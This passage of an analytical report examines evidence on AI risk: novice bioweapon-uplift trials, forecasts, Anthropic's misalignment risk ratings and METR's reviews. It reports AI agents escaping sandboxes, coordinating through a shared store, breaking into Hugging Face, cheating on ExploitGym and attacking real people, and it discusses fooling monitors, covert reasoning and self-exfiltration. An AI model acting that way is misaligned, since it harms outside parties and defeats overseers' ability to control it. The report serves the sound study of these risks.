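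The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The three core tasks were steps towards producing a harmless virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

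The main result is weak evidence of no effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

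where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the completion rates without and with AI. The two constants give a one-sided test at the 5% level an 80% chance of finding a real difference. To detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had. Doll's 1960 study of X-rays in pregnancy was inconclusive for the same reason.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who got past the step was higher in the AI group. These results are more tentative than the main comparison because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing how few people had finished. Still,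 they suggest that the models of mid-2025 gave a modest benefit and that a fivefold benefit is unlikely.

The trial is relevant to CB-1 because many participants had roughly the training the threshold describes. But they did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. They were also forbidden to study at home, which someone planning an attack would presumably do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

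### Why beginners did better on paper

In another trial, beginners answered biology questions and did coding tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI. Beginners with and without AI did about equally well on a set of long-form virology questions.

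| What people did | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a plan to acquire a weapon (average score, Opus 4) | 25% | 63% |
| Answered questions and did tasks on a computer (accuracy) | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Grew cells in a laboratory (success) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues add that beginners may not notice when a model is wrong or know what to ask next. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping,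 while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

The models' own mistakes are another explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, focusing on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong materials as well as right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the reviewers' count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

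The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would do, because people who got the planning right were perhaps more careful in the laboratory too. If poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle, a better model would not help much, but if bad advice was, uplift should grow as the advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, though the user must still do the work.

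CB-1 concerns what people can do with a model's help, so a laboratory trial is a better measure of it than a written test. A developer that relies on written tests will probably apply safeguards before a model gives beginners much practical help. How much earlier is unknown, because the only large laboratory trial used models that were already out of date when its results appeared in February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. The trial is therefore evidence that the precaution of May 2025 may have come early, but poor evidence that a 2026 model is below the threshold.

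### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on the laboratory paper, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy. It said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

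The trial by Hong and colleagues ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared about six months later. That is very fast compared with asbestos, but it was still too slow because the AI models had changed in the meantime. At Rochdale, the deaths reflected dustier conditions than the current ones. With AI the bias can run the other way, because a reassuring result may describe models weaker than the ones people are using.

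The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do about its thresholds. According to GovAI, the company committed in the first version to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

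Much of Anthropic's reasoning concerned competitors and slow government action, but the poor evidence also mattered. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act. Because it was unsure whether models had crossed one, its case for action was weak.

Anthropic had already begun moving away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. In its 2026 policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible if tests go out of date within months, but it means outsiders cannot know in advance what result would settle the question.

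On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and responded to the difficulty by publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage. Later in the year, it had similar difficulty making judgements about biology.

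### Disputes over the higher threshold

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, so the debate is now about CB-2, for which beginners are not the right people to study. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, one on virology procedures and one on catastrophic scenarios. Biologists with doctorates did markedly better with the model than with the internet alone, but none of their plans appeared fully workable.

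In May Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2, saying it wanted to track the threat more closely. The March 2025 version of its policy had set a high threshold at models that could substantially improve the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such help is not enough to cross CB-2, which requires the model to replace a rare expert, although significant help for beginners is enough to cross CB-1. There may be good reasons for that difference, but no record of attacks exists to show whether the new wording is closer to the real danger than the old.

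In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the judgement depends heavily on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one or two could change the conclusion. Larger panels would help, but perhaps only a few hundred people have the skills that CB-2 concerns, so there are few qualified judges to recruit.

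Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. This let the company release the model for other work, but it also shut out people with legitimate questions, since dangerous research can look much like ordinary research. No one can count the attacks this prevents, though Anthropic can count the questions it blocks.

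### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Forecasting is one way to estimate *N* and *p*. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a method for converting capability test results into estimates of deaths from epidemics started by a lone attacker. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but all were highly uncertain.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median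 expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Waiting for epidemics would be an impractical way to check these numbers. By the rule of three, ruling out an annual risk of 1.5% would take about 200 years without such an epidemic. A decade without one has a 97% chance of happening if the annual risk is 0.3% and an 86% chance if it is 1.5%, so it would favour the lower figure by only about 1.13 to 1. Even an actual epidemic might be weak evidence about AI, because people could cause one without a model's help.

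The panel also predicted when AI would match the virologists, and most participants thought it would not happen until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test OpenAI's o3, and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025. This was within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had predicted.

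The annual risk has not necessarily been 1.5% since April 2025. The experts were imagining a capability they expected years later, and they may have assumed that other dangerous abilities would arrive with it. Their mistake about timing is a reason to distrust them when they say a danger is far off, but it does not show whether 1.5% was too high or too low.

A second survey produced an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they were known.

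| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People had expected AI to take longer to do well on a written test than it did, and to help beginners in a laboratory more than it did. No simple correction, such as doubling every forecast of danger, would have fixed both mistakes. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the highest predictions for both groups, although differences between such small panels could be partly due to chance.

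The second panel's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline. By then, o3 had met the condition that the first panel expected would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the second panel was made up of different people and answered a slightly broader question, which also covered outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. It still suggests that experts' predictions of how an event would change their estimates are a poor guide to their estimates after the event.

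After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered theirs, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they gave a median of 0.7%. The estimate rose less than fivefold, presumably because beginners with AI models are only one possible cause of an outbreak. The definition also included accidental releases from laboratories.

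Scoring forecasters on such intermediate events can identify people who understand AI tests or laboratory work, but it has not yet separated different views of the final risk. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial gave a median risk of 0.18% before they saw the results, not far from everyone else's 0.3%. The forecasters also predicted the results of a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Their median for the AI group was 7%, or about five people in a group of 77, one more than in 2025.

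## Anthropic's misalignment risk ratings, 2025 to 2026

Biological-weapon thresholds concern people who misuse a model. Anthropic also rates the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. It gives the rating in words and revised it several times between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Main models covered | Rating of catastrophic risk |
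|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

### The ratings up to August 2026

The first rating came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run at the kind of argument that Anthropic's policy would require once its models became more capable. The report assessed sabotage risk, meaning how likely Opus 4 was to take misaligned actions on its own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model that helps with safety research might quietly spoil an experiment, so that researchers later trust a dangerous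 model.

Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They did not think this was enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one. Anthropic (2025) was more confident about extended sabotage than about one-off actions, which give monitors fewer chances to notice. The team called the document a risk report because it described the existing risk without arguing that the risk was below a preset level.

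In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary on the blog sola-fide-web.pages.dev (2026), Anthropic argued, in part, that so many people had used earlier models that it would probably have seen warning signs if any had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals. In April, Anthropic still called the risk very low for Mythos Preview, a much bigger advance, but said the risk was higher than before and work on safeguards would have to speed up to keep risks low.

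Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in a report published on 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). By 14 August, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a similar incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of that incident.

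In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worked through Anthropic's argument claim by claim. By his account, the claims implied that the risk was still very low, but the company chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

### How the August argument fits together

Anthropic calls a particular computation inside a model misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model. The computation does not have to be observable. A model that is scheming while it produces a harmless answer counts as misaligned.

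The argument covers eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code that a later model could exploit, poisoned training data, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference with decisions in a major government. The argument excludes mistakes and sloppy code, so a catastrophe that a model caused by accident would not contradict the rating.

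For these eight routes, Anthropic divides misalignment that nobody deliberately created into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind that researchers already have reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it occurs across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is

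*p* × *h* × *m*,

where *p* is the chance that the misalignment exists, *h* is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and *m* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 grades most of these quantities in numbered claims:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists (*p*) | Harm if it exists (*h*) | Share not prevented (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
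| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Graded with chance (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient. Claim 8 is that misalignment somebody deliberately causes, for example by planting bad training data, poses little risk. Adding the risks together gives the overall rating.

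Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, and says he does not know how anyone would measure its terms. The grades are also hard to multiply. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" in Claim 3 to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in Claim 6 to leave 20% of the harm, while another reader takes them to mean 5% and 40%. The first reader gets 0.2% of the possible harm and the second gets 2%, a tenfold difference, though both could agree with every sentence of the argument.

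Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not appear in the formula, but most of the other claims depend on it. A covert capability is an ability to deliberately get round the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control its models. The evidence is that models do poorly in tests of hidden reasoning. They struggle to plan without writing the plan down, to leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, to disguise their actions and to misbehave only at selected moments. The absence of visible scheming is good evidence that there is no scheming if models lack these abilities, but weak evidence if they have them. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, several later claims fail too.

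A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this one claim. Let *q* be the chance that Claim 1 is false, *r*₀ the risk of catastrophe if it is true and *r*₁ the risk if it is false:

overall risk = (1 − *q*)*r*₀ + *qr*₁.

If *r*₀ is 0.1% and *r*₁ is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.2% when *q* is 1% and about 0.6% when *q* is 5%. A modest loss of confidence in Claim 1 would therefore triple the risk, even if the evidence for the rest of the argument stayed the same. So it was reasonable for Anthropic to raise its rating merely because it had become less certain.

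Claim 3 has a similar weakness. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges that two of these arguments make hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely". If the four arguments were independent and each cut the odds to a third, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. But the arguments from earlier models, deliberate experiments and alignment tests all depend on researchers being able to recognise misalignment, so all three fail if researchers cannot.

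Claim 5 concerns what happens when a model does attempt something harmful. For most reversible harms, Anthropic argues that the model would probably have to make many attempts, that many of them would take place where monitors are watching, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the rest. If monitors catch each attempt with probability *c*, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent attempts is

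1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

A monitor that catches only 5% of attempts would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60, but only a 5% chance of catching a model that needed a single attempt. The 95% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent, and a model that knew of a blind spot would use it every time. Mowshowitz adds that the warning might resemble the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, in which case staff might not react to it. Anthropic has a separate argument about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing that, or limit the damage afterwards.

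### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Observation that would count against it | Could an outsider make it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model completes a secret task in a test, and monitors see nothing wrong in its actions or reasoning | Yes, with access to the model and its written reasoning |
| 2. Known misalignment does little catastrophic harm | A familiar kind of misbehaviour causes severe damage | Yes, if the damage is outside Anthropic |
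| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | An audit finds the same harmful aim across many kinds of task | Partly, in models that outsiders can test |
| 4. Context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Someone finds conditions in which a well-behaved model becomes dangerous | Partly, but nobody can try every set of conditions |
| 5. Safeguards will probably limit harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Staged attacks get past the monitors, or staff find old incidents that monitors missed | Only with Anthropic's cooperation |
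| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from pervasive misalignment | Safeguards fail against a model that researchers have deliberately made misaligned | Only in experiments with a substitute model |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Serious harm occurs by some other route, or nearly does | Yes, if it becomes public |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Someone finds a backdoor or poisoned training data | Rarely, without access to Anthropic's systems |

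All eight claims are falsifiable to some degree without a catastrophe. The difficulty is mostly that outsiders lack access. They cannot run their own tests on Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 but which Anthropic uses only internally. They also depend on Anthropic to disclose failures in its own systems. For example, the August report revealed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats over eleven months.

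Claim 6 is the hardest to test because it concerns misalignment hidden so well that nobody has found it, and people would have to find it to see how well the safeguards had worked. Mowshowitz rejects this claim because he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have mitigated a problem it failed to detect. He also rejects Claim 7, citing the events at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, most of the harm there was incidental to what the AI was trying to do, and Anthropic's list of deliberate threats does not cover such harm well. He argues that ruling out the eight threats on the list is little evidence against an unforeseen one, because Anthropic chose the eight and prepared for them.

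### Relying on earlier models

Some of the argument rests on Anthropic having already deployed many models without a visible catastrophe. This reasoning is explicit in Claim 3, as it was in the first claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026. Claim 4 rests on a weaker version of it, and Claim 2 rests partly on the absence of any sign that models had caused covert harm.

This is stronger evidence than a count of years without disaster, because Anthropic is also looking for smaller warning signs, which should be more common than catastrophes. Its value depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice them. Let *d* be the chance that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in an earlier model if it was there. Assuming no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the earlier models were misaligned by 1 − *d*. The odds fall to a tenth of what they were if *d* is 90%, but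 only to four-fifths if *d* is 20%.

Anthropic has since gained some evidence about *d*. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering material to share with METR. That incident occurred in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It was already in Anthropic's records, but nobody there had noticed it, when the company rated the risk as very low in February, partly because of its experience with earlier models.

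The incident shows that a record can look clean because nobody has searched it well enough. Anthropic already had the evidence and could have found it with a better search, whereas much of the evidence of cancer at Rochdale did not yet exist when the company's doctors offered reassurance. The incident does not show that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue.

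The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents but no others that were as serious. This makes it much less likely that similar break-ins remain undiscovered. But the first scan looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model deliberately doing bad safety research.

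Earlier models are also a poor guide if the new ones are very different. Mowshowitz equates the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with several ordinary releases. If models become able to hide misbehaviour at some level of ability, a clean record from models below that level is no evidence about models above it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, noting that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

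### METR's reviews

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the first one. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and other unpublished material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR and a separate team inside Anthropic both accepted the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The reviewers had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were honest, and acknowledged that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

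METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report that Anthropic wrote on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It again saw an unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR broadly accepted that the risk was low and wrote that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's main concerns were that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

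In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a separate document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026, after reviewing its section on automated research. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development in any field. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and that METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

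METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since found that Opus 4.6 could not do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field. The second reason relies on about three months without a report. That is fair in this case, since thousands of companies would be eager to announce such a success, but a model that was sabotaging research would have an incentive to hide it.

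METR has also tested the monitoring that Claim 5 depends on. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. This conclusion holds only as long as models need to write down their plans.

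The review of the August argument about misalignment drew on much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. From the report alone, they could check whether the argument was sound, but could not look for transcripts that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

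In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had far more access. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Model 2 had scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

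Most readers cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it differently.

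### Models that recognise a test

Testing an AI model can change the behaviour that testers are trying to measure. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Asbestos measurement does not have this problem, because counting fibres does not change them. Even if a factory manager cleaned up before an inspection, the inspector's sample would still be a true measure of the air that day.

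Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of the scenarios, always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at rate *r* in the others. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at the rate (1 − *a*)*r*, so

*r* = observed rate ÷ (1 − *a*).

If testers see misbehaviour in 1% of scenarios, the rate without suspicion is about 1.8% when *a* is 43% and 25% when *a* is 96%.

Both percentages come from tests of Mythos 5.2, but they measure different things. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. On this measure, the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*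 (2026), by the LessWrong contributor cheema. The 96% comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which need not have changed its behaviour.

Testers therefore need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives almost no information about this, including whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse. Testers could estimate the effect by comparing the model's behaviour in the same scenarios with and without the suspicion.

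Models do not always behave better when they believe they are being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Otherwise developers could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing out that the model knew it was being tested, while still counting good results in its favour.

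Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the new model's risk as low in November. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater tendency to notice tests. Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October about which of these explained the better behavior of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

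Suspicion alone could account for a fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it prevented about 92% of the misbehaviour. Anthropic's figure of 43% is far too small for that, although it comes from different scenarios. Opus 5.5 also did about as well as Mythos 5.2 in the weakened environment, at 3.3%, with a lower awareness score. Better training therefore probably explains much of the improvement. Nobody can be sure, because AISI's 96% leaves very few cases in which the model did not consider that it was in an alignment test.

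Reading the model's reasoning is one way round the problem, because a line such as "this looks like a test" reveals the model's suspicion. But AISI's pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. This is evidence against Claim 1, and it also affects Claim 5, because Anthropic's monitors rely partly on the same written reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence for Claim 1 comes from evaluations, and that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise them and hide its abilities, so they are least reliable for the models with the strongest covert capabilities.

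### Did the evidence move the rating?

There is a good case that Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" in response to evidence. The hack of Hugging Face had made it less confident in one of its arguments for Claim 3, that severe misalignment would be easy to spot. Anthropic gave its own products a worse rating while it was competing to sell them, whereas Turner & Newall tried to stop Doll from publishing. It also published several embarrassing facts that it did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with many of the claims, had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to report them all.

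Anthropic's risk labels are too loosely defined for anyone to refute. In April, Anthropic said the risk had risen but still rated it "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" while acknowledging that the evidence could still support "very low". The subject of the rating also changed, from sabotage to misalignment in high-stakes settings. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the transcripts that the company had not reviewed before the August rating. In 9 of AISI's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The next rating, for a newer and apparently better-behaved model, was again "low". That may well have been correct, but outsiders could not check it, because Anthropic had not stated the boundary between "low" and the next label up.

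Mowshowitz says he now takes such documents seriously but not literally. If a model technically crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds but seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a model seemed dangerous without crossing a threshold, he expects Anthropic would act as though it had. If he is right, safety depends more on Anthropic's judgement than on the wording of its thresholds, and outsiders have to assess that judgement.

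Numerical ratings would make disagreements visible. When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is "very low", one could mean 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 1,000, and readers of the ratings and reviews couldn't tell. Numbers would not bring outcome feedback any sooner, though. If "low" meant less than 1% a year, the rule of three would require about 300 years without a catastrophe to confirm it, and if "very low" meant less than 0.1%, about 3,000.

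## The AI incidents of 2026 as near misses

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next two months, reports emerged that other models under test had acted against real people or organisations. These events were near misses, in which some of the steps towards a catastrophe occurred but the catastrophe did not. They were also an unplanned test of whether developers could contain their own models.

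### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI trains and tests its models as agents, which take many actions in a row without human help. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could fetch software from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found they could pass messages through the store and began leaving notes too. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

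At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the store as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day staff found that someone or something had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the message board was.

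These three warnings came about 46, 14 and 6 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a quicker response.

### The attack on Hugging Face

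The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the 198.

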